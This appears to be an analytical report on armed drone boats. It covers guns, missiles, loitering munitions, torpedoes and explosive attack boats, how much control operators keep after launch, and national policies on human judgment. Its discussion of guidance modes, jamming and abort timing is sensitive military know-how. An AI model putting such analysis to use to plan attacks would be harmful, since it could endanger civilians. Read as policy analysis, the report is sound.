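BAE's previous armed test boat, the P950, was a 9.5 m inflatable with an earlier Seahawk mount. MSI completed firing trials of the gun system in February 2019, according to MSI-Defence Systems' *MSI-DS at Commando Warrior*. In March the P950 tracked manoeuvring fast boats and simulated engaging them in rough water. In July Janes described the boat's first live firings as still to come, on 12–16 August at the West Freugh range in Scotland. They probably took place that month, and the gun was probably on another platform in February.

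The result of the August firings is unclear. Naval News' *BAE Systems Completes P950 RIB USV Trials with MSI RWS* reported that the trials with the armed boat had succeeded, and repeated MSI's statement that the February firings showed "best in class" accuracy. Neither BAE Systems nor MSI gave a hit rate, a range or a number of rounds. Naval News also reported that a trained operator would always make the final decision on engagement and targeting.

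Turkey's gun trials have a similar gap. Sariibrahimoglu, in *Turkey test fires 12.7 mm RCWS integrated into armed unmanned surface vessel*, quoted ULAQ's builders as saying that its .50-calibre version had passed all its tests, but they gave no scores. Sancar, the boat from Havelsan and Yonca, fired a stabilised gun of the same calibre in the Sea of Marmara on 9 September 2025, according to Naval Technology. The crew ran the engagement through ADVENT, a Turkish combat management system, according to Havelsan's announcement in Naval News' *SANCAR Armed USV Completes Live-Fire Trials*. Such a system can combine a ship's sensor data with the drone boat's, so the operator does not have to rely on the gun camera alone.

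### Missiles and torpedoes after launch

Nobody can stop or redirect a bullet once it is fired, but it is in the air for only a second or two. A missile may fly for half a minute, long enough for the target to surrender or a ferry to appear. Whether anyone can still stop or redirect the missile depends on how it is guided.

| Weapon | How it finds the target | What a person can do after launch |
|---|---|---|
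| Spike ER, steered | Operator watches video from the missile | Move the aim point, change targets or steer it away |
| Spike ER, fire-and-forget | Its own seeker | Nothing in this mode |
| Loitering munition of the Switchblade type | Onboard camera, with an operator watching | Call off the attack and try again |
| Cirit | Follows a laser spot | Move the spot |
| Poniard | Its own infrared seeker | Probably nothing |
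| Lightweight torpedo | Its own sonar | Usually nothing |

**Spike.** Rafael announced in March 2017 that a Protector had fired several Spike missiles off Israel. The Jerusalem Post's *First Spike missile launch from unmanned Israeli Navy vehicle* dates the firings to December 2016. Defense Mirror's *Israel's Rafael Test-Fires Spike Missiles Using Protector USV* (2017), citing Jane's, reported that every engagement succeeded, including some while the boat was moving, in waves of up to 1.5 m. Rafael had based the launcher on the Mini-Typhoon gun mount and believed it would work in rougher seas, up to sea state 5. The targets were simulated enemies, and Rafael itself supplied the success rate.

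Rafael did not say which Spike it had fired, but pictures appear to show a launcher for the Spike ER, which has a range of up to 8 km. An operator can watch the video from this missile and direct its aim from the Protector's console, as The Maritime Executive's *Israel Tests Missile-Launching Drone Boat* explained. FlightGlobal, describing the helicopter version, listed three ways to use it:

- In fire-and-forget mode, the missile locks on before launch and then homes by itself.
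- In "fire, observe and update" mode, it also locks on first, but the gunner can change the aim point during the flight.
- In "fire and steer" mode, the gunner launches it before it has locked on to anything and finds the target on the way.

The video reaches the helicopter through an optical fibre that unwinds behind the missile. Jamming does not affect the fibre. On a drone boat, however, the video must also travel from the boat to the operator by radio or satellite, which an enemy can jam.

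The operator also cannot redirect the missile in the last moments before impact. If the missile flies at 200 m/s, a link delay of 0.6 seconds and a reaction time of one second mean that it travels 320 m before a correction reaches it. The operator can steer it away from a ferry that appears early in the flight, but not from a swimmer who becomes visible just before impact.

Several people can share the steps of such an attack. In a 2018 demonstration for NATO, a ship spotted a swarm of hostile boats and reported it to headquarters, which sent a Protector to identify them from long range. The Protector then received an order to fire a Spike missile and simulated the launch, according to Shephard's *Rafael demonstrates Protector USV to NATO* (2018).

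**Loitering munitions from the T38.** A loitering munition is a small flying weapon that can circle while its operator looks for a target. On 23 October 2023, the US Navy launched several from a T38 Devil Ray, a fast drone boat made by the American company MARTAC, in waters around the Arabian Peninsula, and all of them scored direct hits. An operator ashore made the engagement decisions, according to U.S. Naval Forces Central Command's *Exercise Digital Talon Advances Unmanned Lethality at Sea* (2023). Other drone boats and crewed ships had helped find the target, so the operator did not have to rely on the T38's cameras.

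The Navy's video shows someone or something using the munition's camera picture to guide it onto a stationary floating target, Binnie reported in *US 5th Fleet arms USV with loitering munitions*. The munition came from the Lethal Miniature Aerial Missile System programme, through which the US military bought the Switchblade 300. AeroVironment's *Switchblade 300 Datasheet* lists a "wave-off" feature, which lets the operator abandon an attack and commit to it again later. AeroVironment has explained the purpose for the larger Switchblade 600, whose operators can abort at any time if non-combatants appear near the target and then attack the same target or a different one, according to ASDNews' *AeroVironment Introduces Family of Loitering Missile Systems* (2020).

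This kind of weapon gives the operator more control after launch than the others covered here because it can wait while the operator thinks, but that control depends on the link to the operator.

**Cirit.** ULAQ fired its first missiles off Antalya during a Turkish naval exercise in May 2021. On 26 May it launched a Cirit, a 70 mm laser-guided missile, fitted with instruments to send back flight data. It fired missiles with live warheads the next day, according to Defence Turkey's *The World’s First Laser Guided Missile System Integrated AUSV “ULAQ”* (2021). Two live missiles hit a stationary target on a small island 4 km away, half the Cirit's stated maximum range. The crew controlled the boat from a van, Yaylali reported in *Turkey's ULAQ USV completes first live-firing trial*. ULAQ's own sensors detected the target, according to Unmanned Systems Technology's *Armed USV Completes Missile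 Firing Tests* (2021).

The missile steers towards laser light reflected from the target. An operator who sees a child on deck could in principle steer the missile into empty water by moving the laser there, if enough of the flight remains. But keeping the laser pointed at a boat is hard. At 4 km, a pointing error of 0.5 milliradians moves the spot by 2 m, about the width of a small speedboat. A beam from a low boat can also hit a wave crest, or pass over the target and light up the sea behind it. The 2021 firing was at a fixed target on land, which avoids most of these problems. It showed that ULAQ could launch and guide a missile, but gave little evidence that it could hit a moving boat.

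South Korea's **Poniard** is a 70 mm rocket with an infrared camera in its nose. It belongs to the same family as LOGIR, an earlier US Navy project with South Korea. NAVAIR's *LOGIR moves a step closer to the fleet* describes how the LOGIR rocket worked when a helicopter fired it at a moving boat. Before launch, the launcher passed the target's position and velocity to the rocket. The rocket then flew to where the target should be, found it and tracked it until impact.

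The method lets the boat fire at another target immediately. Naval News' *South Korean Guided Rocket Test-Fired from USV at RIMPAC 2024* reported that laser guidance, by contrast, works poorly against several targets at once and hardly works in fog or sea mist. In that test, near Hawaii on 12 July 2024, all six Poniard rockets fired from an American drone boat hit. Six shots is a small sample, and by itself the result is statistically consistent with a true hit rate as low as about 60%, although the rocket had also done well in earlier tests.

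In an October 2023 US Navy test, a drone boat sank its target with six Poniard rockets while an aerial drone watched, according to Naval News' *NAVSEA Showcases Development of Armed Small USVs*. The Navy called this the first complete "unmanned kill chain" for the systems involved. "Unmanned" refers to the vehicles, so a person may still have approved the attack. *K-LOGIR, Korean Low cOst Guided Imaging Rocket and Launcher* (2024), on Chuck Hill's CG Blog, noted that most reports left it unclear whether all six rockets hit a single target. The test is therefore weak evidence that the boat can handle a swarm.

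Poniard's maker, LIG, now wants to sell it for helicopters and for shooting down drones. Poniard was the first foreign weapon of its class certified for US use, according to Naval News' *LIG to Expand Guided Rocket Offerings in the U.S* (2026).

Some missiles offer both kinds of guidance. *Lockheed carries out missile launches directly from a drone boat* (Amir, 2026) reported that a crewless sailboat fired two live missiles during the 2026 RIMPAC, a large American-led naval exercise. Tom's Hardware's *US Navy launches missiles from its first drone sailboat* identified the boat as a Saildrone Surveyor and the missile as the JAGM, which can follow a laser spot or home with its own radar. The guidance mode therefore determines whether a person has any control over the missile after launch.

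**Torpedoes.** Elbit's Seagull launched two lightweight torpedoes off Haifa in 2016. A company spokesperson said the aim was to prove that the systems worked and that such a small boat could launch a torpedo, according to Defense Studies' *Seagull Examines Offensive ASW with Torpedo Trials* (2016). The test did not involve finding or attacking a submarine. The War Zone's *This Israeli Drone Ship May Be Small* noted that Elbit could later connect the torpedo to a combat system that supplied a firing solution.

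Turkey reached a similar stage in April 2023. Its Marlin and Mir boats sped along, stopped and launched what appeared to be recoverable exercise torpedoes, according to The Defense Post's *Turkish Unmanned Surface Vessels Fire Torpedoes for First Time* (2023).

In a torpedo attack, the operator has no video of the target and judges from sonar that a submarine is there and roughly where it is going. The torpedo then searches with its own sonar and attacks what it finds. Most lightweight torpedoes have no link through which anyone could stop them after launch, so navies usually protect their own submarines by keeping them out of the area.

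### What one approval covers

"A human approves every engagement" can describe very different amounts of force:

| Approval covers | Example | What the operator has not checked |
|---|---|---|
| One shot | One steered missile at one speedboat | Very little, if the video lasts until impact |
| One target | The gun may fire at this speedboat until it stops | Who moves into the line of fire during the shooting |
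| One engagement | Six homing rockets at a group of speedboats | Which boat each rocket will hit |
| An area | For the next hour, attack any fast boat within 1 km of the tanker | Every boat that arrives after the approval |

In BAE's trial, one approval covered one target, so the software could not go on to a second boat by itself. But Bahtic does not report how many rounds or how much time the approval allowed, or how the operator would have stopped the gun. These details matter because a Mini-Typhoon machine gun holds up to 230 rounds, which last about 28 seconds at 500 rounds a minute. In that time a fishing boat moving at 10 knots travels 140 m, far enough to end up behind the target. Bullets that miss can skip off the water and carry on for kilometres.

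An operator who approves a salvo gives up more control, especially if the weapons home by themselves. Suppose a rocket receives the speedboat's position and velocity and then flies for 10 seconds. If the speedboat stops just after launch, it will be about 150 m from its predicted position. If a fishing boat is nearer to that position, the rocket may lock on to it instead and kill the people aboard, even though the operator identified the right target and approved the right attack.

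Steerable missiles have a different problem when one person fires several. Ynetnews' *Israel unveils sixth-generation Spike precision missile* reports that a single operator can launch up to four of Rafael's sixth-generation Spikes at once. If they arrive within a few seconds of each other, the operator can't properly watch all four videos. The Jerusalem Post's *RAFAEL's new next-gen precision missile can switch controller mid-flight* reports that another controller can take over a missile in flight, which may help. The second controller would then need the authority to abort an attack that someone else approved.

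Approving fire within an area barely counts as having a human in the loop. A navy could use the phrase because a person has approved something, but nobody has looked at the boat the gun fires on. If a supervisor is watching, the arrangement is called human on the loop.

A careful approval to fire would specify the target, the weapon, a maximum number of rounds and an expiry time measured in seconds. It would also end if the tracker lost the target. These limits are fairly easy to program, but operators would have to approve more often, which is hard for someone supervising several boats.

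### Identifying a target among fishing boats

These limits don't help if the operator approves an attack on the wrong boat. BAE Systems' *We demonstrate our autonomous naval technologies in the solent* describes an early P950 demonstration in which a command team 9 km away identified a "threat boat" from live pictures and sent the drone boat to intercept it. The team knew the exercise included a threat boat, whereas operators off Gaza or in the Strait of Hormuz would see dozens of small boats, nearly all of them harmless.

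The picture is often too coarse to tell a rifle from a fishing rod. A thermal camera with 640 pixels across a 2-degree view shows about 5 cm per pixel at 1 km. At that distance a person's shoulders are about nine pixels wide, but a rifle barrel and a fishing rod are both thinner than one pixel. At 500 m the barrel would be about one pixel thick in perfect conditions. Haze, spray and video compression make the picture worse.

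Behaviour can be just as misleading. Fishermen sometimes speed towards a large ship to warn it away from their nets, which looks a lot like an attack from the ship. They may not have a radio on the right channel or understand a warning in English. In July 2012 a security team on the US Navy supply ship USNS Rappahannock fired a .50-calibre machine gun at a small boat approaching off Dubai, killing an Indian fisherman and wounding three others. The Navy said the boat had ignored warnings, while survivors said they had received none. The team could see the boat directly, without the limits of a camera.

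False alarms can also outnumber real ones when threats are rare. Suppose 200 small boats pass the tanker in a week, one of them is hostile, and the operator correctly judges 95% of hostile boats and 95% of harmless ones. The operator will probably spot the attacker, but will also mistake about ten harmless boats for attackers. Even at 99% accuracy, the operator would mistake about two harmless boats for attackers.

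Operators can reduce these errors by using a loudspeaker, firing a flare, getting a second view from an aerial drone or moving the drone boat between the unidentified boat and the tanker. Because no one is aboard the drone boat, they can let a suspicious boat come closer than the crew of a patrol boat would, provided the tanker is far enough away. At night, the two boats may have to be within 500 m of each other for operators to see who is aboard the suspicious one, even if the gun can hit it from 1 km.

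## Explosive boats that are themselves the weapon

The operator of a drone boat armed with a gun can bring it closer to a suspicious vessel for a better look and then hold fire. With a one-way attack boat, moving closer is already part of the attack, because the operator attacks by steering the boat into the target.

### Where a person can decide

A person can step in at four points:

1. Choosing the target. A commander selects a ship or a pier, perhaps from aerial or satellite images taken hours earlier.
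2. Launching the boat. It may still be a long way from the target, and it can turn back.
3. Releasing it into the final run. An operator checks the target through a camera on the boat or an aircraft, then sends the boat in.
4. Aborting. The operator turns the boat away, stops it or disarms the charge before impact.

A navy doesn't have to use all four. A boat can run from launch to impact without the last two. Turkey's Yaktu has a range of 200 nautical miles at 20 knots, so it could hit something ten hours after anyone last made a decision, and in that time a hospital ship could take a warship's place at its berth.

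One advantage of an explosive boat over most missiles is that it can stop. An operator could hold it two miles from the target, wait for a clear view, and then either release it to attack or bring it home.

An attack gets much harder to abort as the boat nears its target. At 50 knots, roughly the top speed of the new Turkish boats, an attack boat covers the last kilometre in 39 seconds. A fishing boat doing 10 knots moves 200 m in that time, so it can be well clear when the run begins and still end up in the way. With a satellite delay of 0.6 seconds and a reaction time of one second, the attack boat travels 41 m before it starts to respond. If its tightest turn has a radius of 135 m, it travels about another 60 m before it has moved 15 m sideways. The operator therefore has to notice the fishing boat at least 100 m, or four seconds, before impact. Disarming the charge is quicker, but a 1.7-tonne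 boat at 50 knots could still kill people by hitting them.

A boat that misses or malfunctions is still full of explosives. In August 1944 the US Navy prepared 54 radio-controlled landing craft, each carrying four tons of TNT, to clear obstacles off the beaches of southern France. Inside Unmanned Systems' *U.S. Navy Corsairs Just Conducted Its First Kamikaze Drone Boat Attack* (2026) reports that they worked well at one landing zone, although one explosion caused heavy casualties on an American submarine chaser. At another, most malfunctioned, and Allied warships had to destroy some that veered towards friendly ships.

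### Three ways to steer the last kilometre

Terminal guidance is the steering of a weapon in the last stretch before impact. The table compares three basic designs, which a real boat could combine.

| | Steering by live video | Fixed target position | Image recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person's role after launch | Steers until impact | None needed | Approves a particular target, or only an area and a type of target |
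| Link fails 1 km out | Boat stops, turns away or holds its last heading, depending on its program | Attack continues and nobody can call it off | Attack continues unless the designers have made it stop |
| Civilian vessel crosses the path | Operator can avoid it, if the camera shows it in time | Boat hits it, unless avoidance software works | Software may avoid it, hit it or mistake it for the target |
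| Best suited to | Moving or moored targets, with a good link | Piers and moored ships | Moving or moored targets, under jamming |

Steering by video keeps a person in control for longest, but it depends on the link in the last kilometre, when jamming is most likely to succeed. If the link fails, the failsafe chosen by the designers determines whether the attack continues. If the boat holds its last heading, an error of 1 degree moves the point of impact by only 17 m over a kilometre, so the boat would probably still hit a large moored ship. A ship moving at 15 knots would have travelled 300 m by the time the boat arrived. A boat that stops or disarms itself is safer for bystanders, but a defender could then stop an attack with a jammer.

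A boat aimed at a fixed position needs no communications link. Jamming its satellite navigation in the last kilometre wouldn't help the defender much either, since good inertial sensors might drift by less than a metre in the 39 seconds it takes to cover that distance. The weakness is that the boat rams whatever is at that position when it arrives. Collision-avoidance software could steer it around a fishing boat on the way, but the software would have to make an exception for the target. An error could make the boat avoid its target or ram something else.

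Image recognition covers two different arrangements. In the first, a person marks a target and the software keeps tracking it. Defence Blog's *Turkey's STM debuts new AI-guided kamikaze drone* describes this in the ALPAGU-B, a small flying munition that can stay locked on through jamming and evasive manoeuvres after a person authorises the strike. The Turkish firm STM makes both the ALPAGU-B and the Yaktu boat, so it could plausibly put similar software in the boat, but that isn't evidence that it has.

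In the second arrangement, a person approves a type of vessel or an area, and the software picks the target within it. No one has looked at the particular ship that the boat hits. This difference affects whether a boat counts as an autonomous weapon, but an observer cannot see it from outside because both kinds of boat need much the same camera and computer.

### The strike on Bandar Abbas

On 12 July 2026, three American Corsairs attacked Iran's Bandar Abbas naval base. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, called it the first time US forces had used sea drones in combat (*U.S. Sea Drones Strike Submarine and Ship Maintenance Facility in Iran*, 2026), which is true only if the 1944 boats are excluded. The Corsair, built by Saronic, is also the type that appears to have stalled before the 2025 collision off California. It is 24 feet (7.3 m) long,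 reaches 35 knots and can carry 1,000 pounds (Barrett, *Sea drones strike Iranian port in combat first for US*, 2026).

The target was a submarine and ship maintenance facility. Breaking Defense's *In first, US uses sea drones in combat in Iran strikes* (2026) describes CENTCOM's 24-second video, which includes a view from the bow of one boat as it approaches a dock with a small submarine on it, followed by three explosions. Naval News' *CENTCOM Deploys Saronic Corsair USV Against Iranian Submarine At Bandar Abbas* (2026) reports that footage from an aircraft overhead shows the boats coming in at different angles.

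The target was a Ghadir-class midget submarine hanging from a gantry. Its conning tower was off for maintenance, so it was apparently not ready for sea. Inside Unmanned Systems reported that the explosion started a fire. Blenkin (2026), in *Saronic pitches Corsair USV to the ADF*, wrote that the boats destroyed the submarine, but that the video ends too soon to show the extent of the damage. The safest conclusion is that all three boats reached the base and exploded, and that the lasting damage is unclear.

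CENTCOM did not explain in its statement who or what steered the boats, or whether anyone could have called them off. The boat must have transmitted the bow camera's video before it exploded, so a video link was almost certainly working for at least part of the final approach. An operator could have used that link to steer, but a boat steering itself could have sent the same video to someone who was only watching. Since the dock didn't move, any of the three designs could have hit it.

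Some evidence suggests the boats could have operated without a communications link. In an account of its Corsair tests published by Marine Link, Saronic said it had run several intercept missions, by day and night, with a simulated loss of communications. However, an intercept isn't necessarily a ramming attack. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) said there was a need for boats that could intercept uncooperative vessels "with minimal human oversight", but that stated need is little evidence of what the Pentagon used in July.

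Saronic's public descriptions of the Corsair may not apply to these boats. The company said the strike used military variants, which WorkBoat's *US built USV strikes Iran in first combat use* distinguished from the commercial versions. Customers can also add their own autonomy software. The usual practice of Task Force 59, the US Navy unit that operates Corsairs in the region, may not have applied either, because CENTCOM reportedly ran the attack itself.

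It is also unclear whether Iran tried to jam the boats. The Space Review reported that Iran had widely disrupted GPS, ship transponders and Starlink during the war, which would make onboard guidance attractive. But American aircraft had already destroyed radars and air defences around Bandar Abbas. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Forces Use Unmanned Bomb Boat to Attack Iranian Shipyard* (2026) took the daylight attack as a sign that the base was by then fairly safe to approach by sea. If so, the strike is weak evidence of how Corsairs would do against a defended port.

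### What Ukraine's boats add

Ukraine has much more experience of attacking an enemy that shoots back and jams signals. Operators beyond the horizon have mostly steered its boats by live video. In October 2022, video from boats attacking Sevastopol showed them weaving as a helicopter fired on them. In February 2024, several Magura boats hit the Russian corvette Ivanovets one after another. Blenkin reported that a Ukrainian boat sank a Russian patrol ship at its dock in Gelendzhik in July 2026.

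These attacks show that remote steering can work in a real war, often enough to drive a large navy out of much of the Black Sea. Ukraine publishes video of hits, but there is no public count of boats that lost their link on the way, so the failure rate is not publicly known. In one well-known failure, described in Walter Isaacson's biography of Elon Musk, Ukrainian boats heading for Crimea in 2022 lost their Starlink connection and washed ashore. Isaacson later clarified that Starlink had never been switched on in that area and that Musk had refused a request to enable it.

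Sending several boats at one ship is partly a way around this problem, since the attack can succeed even if some lose their links, but it also leaves more explosive boats that nobody controls.

Allies have begun testing the design too. On 24 April 2026, Maguras sank a decommissioned ship off the Philippines during a US-Philippine exercise, according to Defence Blog's *UFORCE confirms Magura drones sank target ship at Balikatan 2026* (2026), though the ship had no defenses.

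### Turkey's explosive boats

Turkey's explosive boats fall roughly into an older group that makers describe as remotely controlled and a newer group that they advertise for its AI. Pirana, a 4.5 m boat from the state arms company MKE, is in the older group. *IDEF 2025* (Yaylali, 2025) described it as remotely operated and built to explode on impact. Shephard Media's *Updated* also describes ULAQ Kama, from the builders of ULAQ, as "a remotely controlled vessel loaded with explosives". Yeni Akit's *Kamikaze İDA ULAQ-6 KAMA denizlerde fırtına gibi esiyor!* (2026) reported that a newer version, ULAQ-6 Kama, appeared in November 2026.

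Tests of the older boats fit those descriptions. Naval News' *Turkish Navy Performs Coordinated UxV Attack during one-of-a-kind Exercise* reports that an Albatros-S attack boat hit its target during an exercise off Antalya after receiving commands from a Bayraktar TB3, a large uncrewed aircraft. Defence Blog's *Turkish firm develops new-gen kamikaze drone boat* reports that a TB3 also controlled Pirana in real time during tests in 2025. "Controlled" probably means that the aircraft relayed an operator's commands, which would extend the link far beyond the horizon. It is less clear whether the operator steered the boat all the way to impact or only sent it towards the target.

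Pirana's attack run at an exercise in October 2026 is similarly hard to interpret, because Anadolu Ajansı didn't report how the boat found its target. At the same exercise, a small aerial drone flown by video destroyed an explosive boat, so the Turkish navy is also practising defence against these weapons.

The makers of the newer boats claim more. Aselsan says cameras on Tufan support navigation, obstacle avoidance and target detection, and that groups of boats can split up for scouting and attack. These are most of the capabilities needed for image-guided attacks, but a boat that can detect targets can't necessarily choose among them. Tufan's builder says the boat has completed sea trials, without giving details. Ozberk notes that public material doesn't specify the degree of autonomy or the control arrangements.

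In its press release for Yaktu, published by Naval News as *STM Unveils YAKTU Swarm Kamikaze Unmanned Surface Vehicle* (2026), STM promises "autonomous navigation with AI-enabled mission execution" and attacks on manoeuvring ships. A fixed target position would not be enough to hit such a ship, so either a person steers the boat, the boat tracks the ship itself, or something else keeps sending it the ship's position. STM doesn't say which, and the release doesn't mention an operator.

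That omission doesn't prove there is no operator. Yaktu has radio and satellite links, and Quwa's *Turkey Orders 100 Expendable USVs for Naval Swarm Strikes* (2026) reported the same for Tufan. Another Turkish company, Ctech, has developed a satellite terminal and a line-of-sight radio for explosive boats, according to Yeni Akit's *Dünyayı şoke eden teknoloji!* (2026). This equipment would let a person approve or abort an attack, but a swarm could also use it only to exchange data.

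The hardest Turkish design to supervise may be Çaka, a submersible explosive boat that Havelsan and three other companies showed as a model in 2023. *IDEF 2023* (Karle, 2023) reported that one partner was supplying optical systems for navigation. Ordinary radio barely penetrates seawater, so if Çaka made its final run with its antenna underwater, an operator could neither watch nor stop it. It is unclear whether the companies intend this or have built a working boat. Havelsan has published little about the boat it is to supply for Turkey's order of about 100.

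### Britain and Israel

It is unclear whether Britain or Israel has an explosive boat. Israel's publicly described armed boats are meant to return after a mission. Britain's K3 Scout is not known to carry explosives, but its payload bay could hold more than the Corsair's 1,000 pounds (about 450 kg).

A boat's advertised role may indicate little about how it will be used. Saronic lists surveillance and logistics among the Corsair's missions, and in June 2026 the US Navy used one to pick up two helicopter crew members off Oman. About a month later, three other Corsairs carried explosives into Bandar Abbas.

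## What national policies on human judgment require at sea

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so the limits on an attack boat that finds its own target come from the general law of war and its owner's national policy. Britain and the United States publish their policies in some detail. Israel and Turkey publish very little, so most evidence of their views comes from UN meetings and votes.

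### Britain

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (June 2022) sets Britain's basic rule, which requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The ministry says this could mean supervising the weapon in real time or exercising control "through the setting of a system's operational parameters", which for a boat could be an area and a time limit. British policy therefore doesn't always require a human in the loop, or even on the loop.

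The ministry says in an annex that Britain has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any. The UK government told the UN in 2024 that "fully autonomous" means operating without context-appropriate human involvement, or outside human responsibility. This definition is close to circular, because a boat no longer counts as fully autonomous once officials decide that setting an area and a time limit is appropriate involvement.

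The 2022 document is a statement of policy, which ministers can change without a vote in Parliament. JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), is the directive that puts it into practice. It binds the ministry's own staff, using "must" for compulsory requirements and "should" for good practice. For every context in which the forces will use a system, someone must set out where people are involved and who is accountable. But the cover note describes the directive as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools are unfinished. Projects that can't comply with a requirement may adapt it if they assess and manage the extra risk.

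British critics have mostly objected to the vagueness of the government's position. In *New UK Government position on "autonomous weapons"*, the campaign group Article 36 welcomed the idea of a line that machines should not cross but found little detail about where it lies. Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons* (2022) records a House of Lords question from that September asking whether officers would get operational guidance on which weapons and uses were acceptable. In December 2023 a Lords committee on AI in weapon systems recommended that the government adopt an operational definition of an autonomous weapon, but the government declined in its reply two months later.

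Little seems to have changed since. JSP 936 calls for a review at least every two years, so one was due in November 2026, but no revised version appears to be public. Cole and Wilkinson wrote in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) that Britain's new government had increased its ambitions for military AI. Later in October, a Foreign Office minister answered a question about how Britain was working with others to regulate it. The minister listed a UN resolution, a series of international meetings on responsible military AI, and work with NATO, but did not mention a treaty (UK Parliament, *Armed Conflict*, 2026).

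### Israel and Turkey

Neither Israel nor Turkey appears to have published a military directive on autonomous weapons, though either may have a secret one.

At the UN talks in Geneva, Israeli diplomats have argued that existing law is sufficient, that commanders exercise judgment when they decide to activate a weapon, and that more precise weapons could spare civilians. Turkish diplomats have supported human control in general terms but considered a ban premature while countries disagree about definitions. These positions are broad enough to allow almost any boat that Israel or Turkey now builds.

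Israel and Turkey abstained in December 2023, when the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, and again on a second resolution a year later. Britain and the United States voted for both. In November 2025, in the Assembly's disarmament committee, Israel and the United States voted against a third resolution, Turkey abstained and Britain voted in favour. Because the resolutions mainly called for reports and talks, the votes are better evidence of how much each government wants a treaty than of how it would control an armed drone boat.

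Israel and Turkey have accepted some general commitments. According to HCSS (2025), a Dutch research centre, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which the Geneva talks take place, endorsed 11 guiding principles in 2019. One is that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. The parties act by consensus, so Israel, Turkey, Britain and the United States all accepted the principles.

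All four have also endorsed a declaration on responsible military AI, whose text Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has published. The declaration calls for accountable use "within a responsible human chain of command and control". Neither document is legally binding, and neither is specific enough to settle whether a particular boat may fire.

### The United States and NATO

The current version of the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, took effect on 25 January 2023. It binds the department and covers armed platforms that people operate remotely, so it applies to simple gun boats as well as more automated ones. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

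The directive classifies weapons mainly by the operator's role in choosing targets, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. Senior officials must review some autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding.

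That review may have had little effect in its first decade. Around the time of the 2023 revision, Breaking Defense quoted a Pentagon statement implying that no programme had been required to undergo it. Either no programme had met the conditions for review, or officials had waived it, which the deputy secretary of defense can do "in cases of urgent military need". The Emerging Technology Observatory summarises a provision under which the Pentagon would have to tell Congress about any waiver within 30 days.

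On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to ...", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. In a letter to the defence secretary, Gallego (2026) warned against a revision that cut testing or weakened human judgment. The deadline was 3 September, but no new edition appears to be public, so the 2023 text is probably still in force.

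A draft US defence bill would put the human-judgment requirement into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Operators would need a way to supervise and stop the weapon, and the system would have to keep records of its target data and logic. The Senate committee finished its draft in June, and it is unclear whether these provisions will become law.

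NATO's principles are broader. One, as quoted in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional journal, refers to "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and emphasizes human responsibility. Another, governability, includes the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Britain, Turkey and the United States have agreed to the principles, which NATO adopted in 2021; Israel is not a member. The principles are political commitments and leave each country to write its own rules.

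### Definition, approval and testing

The policies differ on what counts as an autonomous weapon, who must approve it and how much testing it needs. A country can be strict on one of these and lenient on another.

| | What counts as autonomous | Who approves the system | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | No fixed definition for weapons | Naval or other service managers for lower risks; the ministry's second most senior official, or ministers, for the highest | Evidence of performance in a defined operating context, to a standard that matches the risk |
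| United States | Selects and engages targets without further action by an operator | Senior officials, twice, unless the weapon is exempt or gets a waiver | Evidence of performance under realistic conditions |
| NATO | No threshold in the principles | Each member | General commitment to reliability |
| Israel and Turkey | No published definition | Unclear | Unclear |

These approvals cover whether a navy may build or field a weapon, not who approves a particular shot. The chain of command usually decides that under its rules of engagement. For example, a minister in London could approve a boat, and a lieutenant could then be the only person who sees its target.

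Without a common definition, allies can classify the same armed boat differently. Britain's JSP 936 describes an autonomous system as one that can decide how to pursue a goal set by people without depending on their oversight. BAE's P38 test boat, which patrolled and chased a vessel by itself, would probably fit that description. But its gun fired only at a target that an operator had approved, so in American terms the weapon was semi-autonomous. In July 2026, Just Security published an argument that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, even within the American debate.

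Britain's testing rules are the most useful for judging a boat. Developers must define the conditions the AI is meant for and work out how it should respond to reasonably expected inputs outside them. They must also set limits on its behaviour, which may be geographic, time-based or functional. If the ministry buys civilian software, staff must identify how military conditions differ from those it was designed for. A camera system trained to recognise ships in ordinary traffic would need to be tested again in smoke and darkness, and against warships disguised as trawlers.

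The British defence ministry is less strict about sharing or exporting AI than about using foreign AI. A responsible officer *must* be satisfied that foreign AI meets British policy before British forces use it. When Britain shares or exports its own AI, the officer *should* be satisfied, "as far as possible", that the recipient's use would be in line with that policy.

### Three cases

The three cases below show how the rules would probably apply. The third case has two versions, depending on whether a person or the boat chooses the ship.

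| Case | Britain | United States | Israel and Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person aims and fires a gun remotely | Allowed | Allowed without senior review | Fits their public statements |
| Software fires at a target a person has approved | Probably allowed, with extra scrutiny | Semi-autonomous; no senior review | Probably fits their public statements |
| Attack boat loses its link, then finds the ship a person chose | Possibly allowed, within tight limits | Probably semi-autonomous | Unclear |
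| Attack boat loses its link, then chooses a ship itself | Depends on the limits people set | Autonomous; needs senior review or a waiver | Unclear |

A remotely fired gun is an easy case because a person chooses the target and when to fire. But JSP 936 applies to AI that detects or recognises objects, so a camera that flags suspicious boats would still need testing, even if a gunner pulls the trigger. None of the published policies sets a minimum picture quality for the gunner or a maximum link delay, so a gunner who can't tell a rifle from a fishing rod still counts as a human in control.

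BAE's November 2026 trial is the clearest example of software that fires at an approved target. Under the American directive, the operator's selection of the target matters much more than the software's choice of when to fire. Britain would examine such software more closely, because JSP 936 lists AI in "kinetic effects" (physical force) among the uses that merit special attention. The level of approval would depend on the risk that remains after safeguards. The policies don't specify how long an operator's approval may last.

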